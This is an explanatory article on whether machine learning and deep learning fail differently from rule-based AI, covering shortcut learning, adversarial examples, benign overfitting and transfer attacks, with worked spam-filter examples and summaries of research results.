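# Do Machine Learning and Deep Learning Fail Differently from Other AI?

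## What the three terms mean and how failures can be compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as understanding speech, recognising faces or playing chess. Machine learning is one way to build such machines, in which a programmer chooses a program with adjustable parameters and a procedure then fits those parameters to data. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn their features (the properties of the input on which they base an output) together with the final decision. Textbooks usually draw deep learning as a subset of machine learning, and machine learning as a subset of AI.

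The drawing groups methods, but failures may not fall into the same groups. Whether they do matters to an engineer trying to fix a fault. If every program fitted to data has the fault, replacing a neural network with a simpler learned model will not remove it. If the fault arises only in systems that learn their own features, that replacement may remove it. If hand-written programs have the fault too, avoiding machine learning altogether will not prevent it.

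### The nested definitions

Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop that John McCarthy organised at Dartmouth College in 1956. The workshop proposal, quoted in the textbook Deep Learning with Python, started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The proposal therefore set a goal for the field without specifying a method.

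One early method was to write the description down. The authors of an expert system watched a human specialist at work and turned the specialist's decisions into rules; Raschka, in *Introduction to Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, likens the result to a complex program of deeply nested if/else statements. Such a program is a rule-based system, meaning an AI system whose behaviour people wrote down as explicit rules, facts or search procedures. (A chess program that works through possible moves by a fixed recipe also counts.)

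Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) contrast this tradition with their own in *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture. In the rule-based tradition, the symbol "Tuesday" has no internal structure, and its meaning comes entirely from its relations to other symbols. In theirs, the system learns from data to represent each thing as a list of numbers. If the lists for Tuesday and Thursday are nearly the same, they have nearly the same effects on later processing, so what the system has learned about one day carries over to the other.

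Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the widely used textbook *Deep Learning*, draw four nested sets where most accounts have three, and give an example for each. The outermost set is AI, and the example of AI outside machine learning is the knowledge base, a store of hand-entered facts and rules. Next is machine learning, with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, as the example. Inside that is the extra set, representation learning. Its example is the shallow autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, which ends up holding a compressed version. The innermost set is deep learning, and its example is the multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of many-layered network.

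A representation is the form in which a system encodes its input internally. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, defines it as a function from raw data to a more compact encoding that makes later tasks easier. People can design this function by hand, as they did for a long time, and Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, observed that this work took much of the effort in applying machine learning. In representation learning, the algorithm learns the function instead. Bengio defines deep learning as the special case in which the algorithm discovers several levels of representation, building more abstract features from less abstract ones. The word "deep" refers only to this stacking. A network is a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), in which each function is a layer, and the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines depth as n, the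 number of layers. There is no agreed value of n at which a network becomes deep.

Deep learning is a kind of machine learning, so any failure that affects every machine learning system also affects every deep learning system. A failure that affects every deep learning system, however, may not affect other machine learning systems. Rule-based systems, such as expert systems, are AI but not machine learning, so their weaknesses don't necessarily apply to machine learning or to AI as a whole.

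The boundary of AI is also loose. Raschka points out that a decision tree that grants loans based on age, income and credit score may well be machine learning, but few people would call it AI. Definitions of AI in laws and technical standards differ too. The boundaries of machine learning and deep learning are firmer, because they depend on how a program acquired its behaviour.

### One spam filter, three designs

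All three kinds of system can filter spam. They take an email as input and label it spam or not spam.

Raschka's example begins with a programmer who notices that many spam messages have subject lines in capital letters and writes a rule by hand to catch them. The rule misses a lot of spam in a real inbox, so the programmer adds a second rule, then a third. A person decided every step of the filter's behaviour. The programmer may well have studied thousands of emails, but those emails affected the filter only through the programmer's judgement.

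The second design is logistic regression on chosen word counts. A person lists words that seem informative, and the program counts how often each occurs in a message. It multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the message is spam. Suppose the list holds only "free" and "invoice", with weights 1.2 and −0.8 and a constant of −1. A message with "free" three times and "invoice" once scores 3.6 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.8, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁸) converts into a probability of about 0.86. A fitting procedure found the weights and the constant from emails that people had already labelled. This is a fixed-feature model because people specified its features in advance and the procedure learned only how to weight them.

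The third design is a deep network that takes the raw text. Each character or short fragment enters as a list of numbers, random at first. Successive layers combine neighbouring lists into new ones, and the last layer turns the final list into a score. No one specifies that words, capitals or web links matter. If an intermediate layer comes to respond to urgent requests for money, however the sender phrases them, it does so because that response lowered the error in training.

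| Design | What a person specified | What the data determined |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | The features, the rules and every threshold | Nothing directly |
| Logistic regression on word counts | The word list, the form of the model, the measure of error, the labelled emails | The weight of each word |
| Deep network on raw text | The number, size and type of layers, the way of splitting text, the measure of error, the labelled emails | The features and their weights |

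In the bottom row, people still decide what counts as spam and choose which emails the system learns from, but they no longer choose the features.

### Fitting behaviour to data

The two learned filters share a principle called empirical risk minimisation. A hypothesis, written h, is one candidate input-to-output function among those that a learning method can choose; for the logistic filter, each possible setting of the weights is one hypothesis. The empirical risk of h is its average error on the training data:

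R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

Here n is the number of training emails, xᵢ is the i-th email, and yᵢ is its label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. h(xᵢ) is the hypothesis's output for that email. The loss ℓ turns an output and a label into a penalty, and Σ adds up the penalties. Learning means searching the available hypotheses for one that makes R̂(h) small, usually with some added preference for simpler ones.

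A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes produce large losses. For the message above, with its spam probability of 0.86, the loss is 0.15 if it was spam and 1.95 if it was not.

The user of a filter cares instead about the expected risk R(h), the average loss on future mail. No one can compute it, so the training average is used in its place. This substitution is sound when the training mail and future mail are independent draws from the same distribution. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call this assumption unrealistic for the real world, where other agents keep changing things, and note that the best systems tend to perform worse in the field than in the laboratory. Any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

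The formula allows three kinds of failure, whatever model is used. The labels yᵢ can be wrong, the loss ℓ can penalise the wrong thing, and a hypothesis can reach a low R̂ for reasons that do not hold outside the training set. A rule-based filter has no R̂, but its programmer can make mistakes very similar to all three.

### Fixed and learned features

The difference between the two learned designs comes down to one extra symbol. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, writes most classes of model in the form

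f(x) = w·φ(x)

where x is the input, φ(x) is a list of features computed from it, w is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. In the logistic filter φ(x) is the list of word counts, and f(x) is the score before its conversion into a probability. φ can be elaborate, and with enough features this form can approximate practically any function. But φ is fixed before training starts. A neural network has the form

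f(x) = w·φ(x, v)

in which v is a second and usually much larger set of parameters that determine the features themselves. Written out by layers, φ(x, v) = σ(Wₚ … σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)) …). Each W is a table of weights belonging to one layer, v is all of these tables together, and σ is a simple non-linear step between layers, for instance replacing negative numbers with zero. Without σ the whole stack would collapse into a single linear layer.

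Wilson attributes the gain to learning a measure of similarity. Two photographs of different faces turned to the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network that has learned to predict the angle encodes them similarly in its deeper layers because they are alike for that task. In the same way, a spam network can encode two fraudulent emails similarly even if they share no words. A word-count filter cannot do this unless somebody has thought of the right feature.

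Both kinds of model usually get their parameters from gradient descent, which makes many small corrections. If the message that the logistic filter gave a spam probability of 0.86 is actually legitimate, the error is 0.86. The gradient for each weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. In logistic regression, it equals the error times the word's count, so it is about 2.6 for "free" and 0.86 for "invoice". Gradient descent moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of "free" falls from 1.2 to about 0.94 and that of "invoice" from −0.8 to about −0.89, which lowers the message's spam probability.

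In a network, the same error is used to adjust the parameters in every W as well as w. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training then updates all the layers in the same step. How much a feature changes depends on the weight that the later layers currently give it, while the best weights for those layers depend on the current features. The MIT notes describe the two as coupled, with the prediction objective shaping whatever features emerge. The procedure does not favour a feature that a person would recognise over one that lowers the loss equally well.

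### Five questions to ask of a failure

"The filter blocked a message from my doctor" describes a result that all three designs can produce. Comparing failures across designs requires breaking them down further, which can mostly be done with five questions.

1. What causes it? In the rule-based filter the cause might be a rule about capital letters that somebody wrote too broadly. In the logistic filter it might be that "results" happened to occur mostly in the spam half of the training emails. In the deep network the cause might be a learned feature that lumps appointment reminders together with fake delivery notices.

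2. What triggers it? Some faults show on ordinary inputs, others only on rare ones, after a distribution shift, or when an attacker alters a message on purpose. Two systems can have the same flaw and differ in how often the world sets it off.

3. How far does one fault spread? The rule about capitals affects messages with capitals in the subject line and no others. The wrong weight for "results" shifts the score of every message containing the word, by an amount one can calculate. Learned features have a potentially wider reach. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, contrast decision trees, where each region of the input space has in effect its own private parameters, with networks, where the same parameters serve many inputs that are not near neighbours. They count this as a strength, since N parameters can then distinguish a number of regions that grows exponentially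 instead of in proportion to N. It also gives a bad feature more places to do damage. The reach can extend past the original product too, because engineers routinely take the early layers of one trained network and reuse them in another.

4. How visible is it? A person can find some faults by reading the program, some by testing it, and some only after harm has occurred. Ordinary tests can miss a great deal. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained a network on 40,000 celebrity photographs to detect lipstick, and it classified 90.79% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one individual, accuracy dropped by only 3.66%. Replacing the eyes cut it by 27.22%. The network had been judging lipstick largely by the eyes, and the original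 score gave no hint of it.

5. How does one repair it? Someone can edit a rule in a minute, though in a large rule base the edit may upset other rules. A learned weight can be set to zero by hand, but the usual remedy is to correct the data and fit again, which moves the other weights as well. A network offers no obvious line to edit, so repair normally means more training, with effects on other behaviour that somebody then has to check.

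Several of these answers about the network are expectations based on how it works. Experiments are needed to test whether deep systems spread faults further, make them harder to find and are harder to repair.

### The test, and what makes it hard to apply

The test for whether a failure belongs to a category is whether it occurs in some of the category's members and in nothing outside it. A failure that occurs in logistic regression and in deep networks but never in rule-based systems belongs to machine learning. One that occurs only in deep networks belongs to deep learning, but if it also occurs in a shallow autoencoder, it belongs to the wider category of representation learning. For AI as a whole, the "outside" is ordinary software, which Zhang, Lipton and colleagues describe in *Dive into Deep Learning* as a rigid set of rules specifying exactly how a program should behave. That description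 comes close to fitting rule-based AI systems too, so few failures are likely to pass the test for AI as a whole.

One well-documented case outside a category is enough to show that a failure isn't unique to that category. A lack of known cases outside it is always weaker evidence that the failure is unique, because it depends on how hard people have looked, and researchers have recently looked much harder at neural networks than at any other kind of AI.

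Two accurate descriptions of the same failure can also give different answers about whether it is specific to machine learning. "The filter stops working when spammers change their habits" is true of all three filters, while "The filter relied on a pattern that lowered its average training error and later stopped holding" is true only of the learned ones. It makes sense to apply the test to causes, and to treat spread, visibility and repair as matters of degree. The same kind of failure can then occur across all AI but be far worse in one part of it.

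The boundary around deep learning is hard to draw because methods other than neural networks also learn representations. Principal component analysis, a statistical method much older than deep learning, finds the directions in which a dataset varies most and re-describes the data in terms of them. The MIT notes show that an autoencoder reduces to this method when all its layers are linear. A modified kernel machine is a stronger example. Ordinary kernel machines predict by comparing a new input with the training examples under a fixed measure of similarity, K(x, x′). Radhakrishnan and colleagues enabled them to learn features through a procedure that fits the machine, measures how sensitive its predictions are to each direction in the input, averages that sensitivity over the training data, stretches the inputs along the directions that matter, and fits again. In the notation of *The Features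 at Convergence Theorem* (2025), K(x, x′) becomes K(Wx, Wx′), where W is a learned table of numbers that can shrink irrelevant directions to zero. This "recursive feature machine" reached state-of-the-art results on two collections of tabular data covering more than 150 datasets. It also reproduces some behaviour once associated with neural networks. One example listed in *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) is grokking, in which accuracy on new data jumps long after the model has fitted its training data perfectly. If a recursive feature machine shares a failure with deep networks, that failure cannot be due to layers of artificial neurons.

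Many products in use combine these designs, which also makes their failures harder to classify. Holloway's *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* describes one example, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The program combined a hand-specified tree search with two deep networks that estimated the likely next moves and the chances of winning. A mail provider can also put a hand-written blocklist in front of a learned classifier. When such a product fails, its label doesn't identify the cause, so someone has to find out which part went wrong or whether the fault lay in how the parts were joined.

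Deep systems also differ from other systems in more than their features. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute deep learning's success partly to very large training sets and huge amounts of computation, and the 2012 image-recognition result that made it famous depended on more than a million labelled pictures. Wilson adds that one type of network now handles text, images and time series, where engineers once built a specialised model for each. A large language model therefore differs from a word-count spam filter in features, size, data and range of tasks, and a failure found only in the language model could come from any of these differences.

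Comparisons are most informative when the systems differ in only one respect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to recognise glasses in photographs of faces. They froze the first layer of one network at its random starting values and let every layer of the other learn. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained network had significantly lower error on new photographs, and its first layer had learned to pick out the pixels around the glasses. Neither the data nor the size of the network can explain the difference in error.

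## What theory predicts for fixed and for learned features

Radhakrishnan and colleagues froze one layer of a network, which removes feature learning from that layer and changes little else. A mathematical derivation can isolate the role of feature learning even more cleanly, because the properties of the model it uses are explicit. A failure that follows from a training average alone, or from a weighted sum of inputs, can't be unique to deep networks. But fixed-feature models may avoid a failure whose derivation requires trainable features.

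### A shortcut chosen for its training error

Suppose a spam filter can use two cues. Cue A, a request for money, correctly labels 90% of messages, both in training and in use. Cue B, the name of a mail server, correctly labels 95% of the training messages, because one group of spammers was using that server while engineers collected the emails. The spammers then switch servers, and cue B correctly labels only 50% of messages in use.

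| Hypothesis | Error in training | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Follow cue A | 10% | 10% |
| Follow cue B | 5% | 50% |

The filter that minimises the empirical risk uses B, so its error in use is 50% instead of 10%. B is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in training but not in use. Collecting more mail from the same period would not help, because it would only confirm the 95%.

Combining the cues doesn't help either. Assume that half the mail is spam and that the two cues make their mistakes independently. Logistic regression then gives A a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 and B a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. It adds a cue's weight when the cue indicates spam and subtracts it when the cue indicates legitimate mail. B outweighs A whenever they disagree, so the model's label always matches B's. In those cases, A only lowers the model's confidence, to 68%.

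Different training data does help. If a share s of the training messages dates from after the spammers moved, B is right for 0.95 − 0.45s of all the training messages. This drops below 0.90 once s exceeds one ninth, so about 11% newer mail is enough to reverse the choice without changing the model.

The calculation involves no layers or learned features, so it applies both to a deep network that reaches the lowest training error and to a programmer who tests two hand-written rules on the same emails and keeps the better one. The programmer might realize that a server's name is a poor reason to call an email spam, but a fitting procedure uses only the error to choose a rule.

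### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The first explanation treated such inputs as rare pockets scattered among normal ones, like rational numbers among the reals. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), later work undermined this idea by showing that adversarial examples form dense regions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, published 2015) proposed a much simpler explanation that starts with linear models.

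Take a linear score w·x, where x lists n inputs and w lists their weights. An attacker adds a small change η, and the score becomes w·x + w·η. Suppose no single input may change by more than ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every input by exactly ε, downwards where its weight is positive and upwards where its weight is negative. The size of the total shift is

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·n·m

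where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε applies to each input separately, but the effects add up, so the shift grows with the number of inputs.

A 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit has n = 784. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 (on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white), the shift is 3.92. This lowers a score of 3 (95% confidence) to −0.92 (about 28%).

A tester who adds random noise of the same size to the pictures will see hardly any effect. If all the weights have size m and each input moves by ε in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or 0.14. The worst-case shift is √n times the typical one, a factor of 28 here and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

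Weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs n grows, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If m falls in proportion to 1/√n, the worst shift still grows in proportion to √n. Goodfellow and colleagues added that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that, but in a linear classifier with enough inputs, such changes can alter the answer.

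The derivation does not depend on how the program got its weights. A scorecard with 784 hand-chosen weights would have the same weakness, so the weakness is a property of weighted sums over many inputs, fitted or not. In practice, though, programs get that many weights by being fitted to data.

Goodfellow and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they too behave almost linearly. Earlier explanations had blamed non-linearity and overfitting. To attack a network, one replaces w with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which acts as the list of weights near that input. This method easily produced adversarial examples, which also worked against other networks. According to *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), near-linearity had by then become the generally accepted explanation.

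The linear derivation proves that adversarial examples don't require hidden layers, but the stronger claim, that linearity also explains them in deep networks, has not held up so well. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If the linear account were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction is significantly more non-linear than a random one. Deep networks may therefore have adversarial examples for additional reasons. Another explanation attributes them to features that predict the label but that a small change can disrupt.

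### Fitting noise and still predicting well

Overfitting long seemed to distinguish deep learning from the rest of machine learning. Textbooks warn that a model with zero training error has fitted the noise in its data and will typically predict poorly. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, could fit randomly labelled images perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same kind of network classified new images well.

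Two standard measures of a model's complexity, Rademacher complexity and VC dimension, depend on how well the model can fit arbitrary labels. By those measures, large networks that can fit arbitrary labels should generalise badly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal sense in which these networks are simple, and they maintained that view in an extended version of their paper in 2021. If they are right, theory developed for simpler models is a poor guide to when deep networks fail.

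Wilson disagrees, and the first part of the reply is to reproduce the effect elsewhere. The name for it is benign overfitting: a model fits noise perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of order 150, trained to minimise

misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x but 1,024 on x¹⁰. The polynomial therefore uses high powers only when the data demand them. Points on a straight line get a straight line, while pure noise gets a curve that passes through every point. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that rules none of them out.

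Wilson also repeated the noisy-label experiment with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The data came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The Gaussian process fitted every altered label and still generalised reasonably well, though its generalisation got steadily worse as more labels were altered. Other researchers have found benign overfitting in logistic regression and ordinary linear regression.

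The second part of the reply is a formal guarantee based on decades-old theory. For a loss that counts each error as 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

R̂(h) is again the empirical risk on n training examples, and R(h) is the expected risk. P(h) is a weight assigned to each hypothesis before looking at the data. If this weight halves for every extra bit needed to write down the hypothesis, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the compressed size of the trained model in bits.

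With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has an expected error at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. Random labels from ten classes carry about 166,000 bits for that many images, and a model that reproduces them all can't normally be any smaller. The formula then adds 107 percentage points to the training error, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The formula therefore distinguishes learning from memorising, as Zhang and colleagues had required of any explanation. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a real network with millions of parameters, and reports that after training, larger networks can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones.

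The two sides agree that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension fail to explain the networks' success, but disagree about whether other existing theory explains it. Either way, the polynomial and the Gaussian process are enough to show that benign overfitting isn't unique to deep learning.

The guarantee covers only new data from the training distribution. In the spam example, the rule "follow cue B" takes very few bits to write down, so with enough training mail the formula would correctly predict an error close to 5% on messages from the old period. The guarantee no longer applies once the spammers change servers.

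Overfitting isn't always benign outside deep learning either. *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) describes the fitted model in each benign case as the sum of a simple component that predicts and a spiky component that absorbs the noise. In linear regression, overfitting is benign only if the data vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the prediction, and weakly in a great many others, across which the noise can spread thinly. The review also describes a kernel method for which benign overfitting can't occur. Even when overfitting is benign, a model that has fitted a wrong label perfectly will repeat it when given the same input again.

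In double descent, a model's error on new data first falls as parameters are added, then rises as the model approaches a perfect fit to the training data, and then falls again. The pattern became prominent in deep learning around 2019, but Wilson traces it to at least 1989 and shows it in both an 18-layer network and a linear model. The linear model receives many features, each equal to the right answer plus random noise. When it has just enough parameters to fit the data perfectly, there are few solutions, and they may depend heavily on the noise. With many more parameters, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and least squares gives the one with the smallest weights. That solution spreads its weight over many noisy copies of the answer, so their errors tend to cancel.

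Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, looked for a way to detect this in actual networks. They estimated how many parameters a trained network effectively uses, separately for training and test inputs. Both double descent and grokking, the late jump in test accuracy, were accompanied by a measurable divergence between the two estimates. You can't detect this divergence from a plain parameter count, which stays the same throughout grokking. They also found parallels between network training and gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees.

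### What remains distinctive of neural networks

Wilson names properties that set neural networks apart, but qualifies all of them. The main one is representation learning. Other methods, such as recursive feature machines, can also learn representations, but neural networks are unusually efficient at it for inputs such as images and sound. Wilson says it isn't entirely clear why.

Large language models can learn in context, which means that they adapt to examples in their input without any change to their parameters. A Gaussian process does something close to this when it receives new data, but large language models do it across an unprecedented range of tasks. Models trained only to continue text have produced forecasts of numerical time series that compete with those of purpose-built systems. Misleading examples in the input can therefore change what a large language model does after testing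 has finished, which is a route to failure that a word-count filter doesn't have.

Mode connectivity is a less familiar property. Training the same network twice from different random starting values produces two quite different sets of parameters, but simple curved paths connect them, and training loss stays close to zero along these paths. Researchers used to assume that high training loss separated the two results. The networks along such a path give different predictions on test inputs, so an engineer can't tell from training loss which of them will behave well in use. Wilson cites work suggesting that even mode connectivity is not entirely unique to neural networks.

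### When training has to build the features

In the two-cue example, the model relied on the shortcut because the shortcut had the lower training error. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network can settle on a shortcut even when the shortcut has the higher training error.

Each input in their problem is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in a small share λ. The remaining numbers are random noise.

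Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about the label, and logistic regression on the raw numbers can't multiply them, so it can use only the shortcut, x₃. If a person adds the product x₁x₂ to the features, it gets more weight than x₃ from the start, because the product determines every label while x₃ is wrong for a share λ of them. When the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves the weights of the product and x₃ in the ratio 1 to 1 − 2λ.

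A network with one hidden layer doesn't need anyone to supply the product. LaBonte and Muthukumar study

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

where p is the number of neurons, wⱼ lists the input weights of neuron j, and aⱼ is its output weight. Four neurons are enough to compute XOR exactly. The right answer is therefore available to the network and has zero training error, but training must first build it out of neurons, whereas x₃ is already there as an input.

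Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once, computing each update from a new batch of examples. The theorem assumes small random starting weights, and a width and batch size that are large enough for d. It also assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so that counterexamples to the shortcut become extremely rare as d grows. Under these conditions, after roughly (log d)/η steps of size η, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. Earlier work had shown that about this many steps are enough to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

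In the proof, training begins with a very short phase in which each neuron's weight on x₃ comes to have the same sign as the neuron's output weight. After that, the weight on x₃ and the weights needed for XOR both grow in proportion to their current size. The weight on x₃ also receives an extra push at every step, roughly √d times as large as the corresponding push towards XOR. It soon dominates, and the network's answer is then x₃ on nearly all inputs.

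For most of the remaining time, the shortcut holds back the correct feature in two ways. First, with logistic loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to the model's error on it, so once the shortcut makes the network 95% confident on ordinary examples, each has only 5% of its maximum effect. The counterexamples still have a large effect individually, but there are too few of them. Second, a neuron with a large weight on x₃ switches on or off almost entirely according to x₃, but computing XOR requires neurons that respond to combinations of x₁ and x₂.

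The training data favour the right cue here, unlike in the two-cue example, where they made the wrong cue look better. The failure comes from the order in which the network learns features. Logistic regression doesn't fail this way if the product is one of its features. The result applies to a form of representation learning, but not specifically to deep learning, because the network has only one hidden layer.

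The outcome is better when counterexamples make up a fixed share λ of the data. The shortcut then stops growing once the network's confidence in it reaches about 1 − λ, its actual reliability. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500 when λ was large enough. Others kept using x₃, so the network never completely lost the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar give an approximate formula for a single idealised neuron, in which the XOR weights grow at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of examples that contradict the shortcut. The rate is about 0.40 when that share is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%. If the XOR weights start at a size of 0.01, they take nearly five times as long to overtake the shortcut at 1% as at 10%. Adding counterexamples helps, as it does with the spam filter, but here their share also determines how long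 training must continue.

### Learning features without neurons

The XOR proof doesn't show whether the trouble comes from neural networks in particular or from learning features by any method. Recursive feature machines help separate these two explanations because they learn features without neurons or backpropagation.

Between rounds of fitting, the method of Radhakrishnan and colleagues stretches the inputs according to a table called the average gradient outer product:

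M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) lists how sensitive the prediction for example i is to each input. If predictions are four times as sensitive to one pixel as to another, the squared distance between two images in the next round gives the first pixel 16 times the weight of the second. The next predictor then tends to rely on the first pixel even more. An easy cue can reinforce itself this way, much as x₃ does in the XOR network. *K-Inverse-RFM* notes that the same step can be added to any differentiable predictor.

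Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that ordinary networks select features in essentially the same way, with the weights of each layer coming to match that layer's version of M. Their experiments support this well, with median correlations above 0.85 across 121 tabular classification tasks, but they proved it only under much narrower conditions, such as a single training example, a single step of training, or training one layer at a time. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative account derived from first principles.

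Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that neural networks and recursive feature machines both favor simple features. In one experiment, they put a small star in the corner of 1,000 photographs, gold for trucks and black for planes. A network trained on these images relied solely on the star. In another, they joined photographs of objects to pictures of handwritten digits, so that either half could reveal the label. The network used mainly the digit.

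A related experiment used 500 photographs of planes and 53 of trucks, again with a star that revealed the class. A network had a test accuracy of about 80% when its training accuracy was nearly 100%, but further training raised test accuracy to 99.38%. A recursive feature machine fitted the training images perfectly from the start, and its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as it learned features. Both models improved by learning to use the star, which also appeared in the test images, so the higher test accuracy reflected a shortcut rather than better generalisation.

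Before its first update, a recursive feature machine is an ordinary kernel machine. In one experiment, the machine had already fitted the training data at that point, so the later change came from feature learning alone. Without feature learning, it did barely better than chance on new images, and with it, the machine depended on a star in the images. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found that extra rounds of feature learning can also make these machines less robust to small adversarial changes in their inputs.

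However, *The Features at Convergence Theorem* cites proofs that fixed kernels can need more data than models that learn features. An engineer who switches to a fixed-feature model to avoid this kind of shortcut may therefore get one that makes more errors of other kinds.

### What these results leave open for large systems

A proof about a small model can show that a failure doesn't require depth, but not how common that failure is in a large model. The XOR result covers two layers of weights with one correct cue and one shortcut, whereas real data contain many of each. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that even extending the result to three layers would be far from straightforward. Recursive feature machines, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues built them, learn features only of the raw input, as a network's first layer does, so they can't show whether features built from other features cause additional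 failures.

Much of the theory of overfitting also relies on a linear approximation. With suitable starting values, the features of very wide networks hardly change during training, so the networks behave like fixed kernel machines. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin note that smaller and perhaps more realistic starting values lead to essentially different behaviour. They add that none of the results they review shows that greater depth improves training or generalisation, although depth probably affects which functions a network can express compactly.

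Jeffares and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and compared two ways of approximating it. One treated all of training as a single linear change from the starting point. The other made a new linear approximation at every step, which allowed the features to change. The step-by-step version was more accurate by orders of magnitude, but it requires gradients for every training and test example at every step, which is probably too much computation for extremely large networks.

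Wilson cites useful generalisation bounds for language models with billions of parameters. These bounds limit the average loss on text from the same source as the training text. A model can satisfy such a bound and still be wrong about a particular medical question, or rely on a cue that disappears when it gets a new kind of user. The bounds also don't describe how a network arranges its features internally, including whether it stores more features than it has dimensions, so that they overlap (superposition). None of these results predicts which of the many available cues a given large model will use.

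## Tests of different model types under attack and on changed data

To learn how often a failure happens in practice, researchers train several types of model on the same data and give them the same test. One common test uses adversarial examples, and another uses inputs from a new source, such as a different hospital.

### Altered inputs that fool a second model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied whether an input altered to fool one model also fools another. They used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and five types of model: a deep network, logistic regression, a decision tree, a linear support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. A linear support vector machine places a flat boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new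 image the label of the training images most like it.

In the first experiment they trained five models of each type, each on its own 10,000 pictures. They then altered 10,000 test pictures until one model got nearly all of them wrong, and tested the other four models of the same type on them. Pictures altered to fool one logistic regression also fooled the others in over 94% of cases. For deep networks the figure was at least 49%, and the other three types were less prone to this. Logistic regression probably did worst because it has essentially one best setting of its weights for a given training set, and similar training sets give similar settings, which is not the case for networks.

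The second experiment tested whether pictures altered to fool one type of model also fooled others. The decision tree did worst, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of them, depending on which model they were made to fool. The deep network did best, misclassifying between 0.8% and 38%. Having all five models vote gave little protection, since pictures made to fool the logistic regression fooled the combined vote 44% of the time.

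An attacker can fool a classifier without knowing what type of model it is. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a logistic regression model to imitate their answers, and altered inputs to fool that model. Amazon's classifier then misclassified 96% of the altered inputs, and Google's misclassified 89%.

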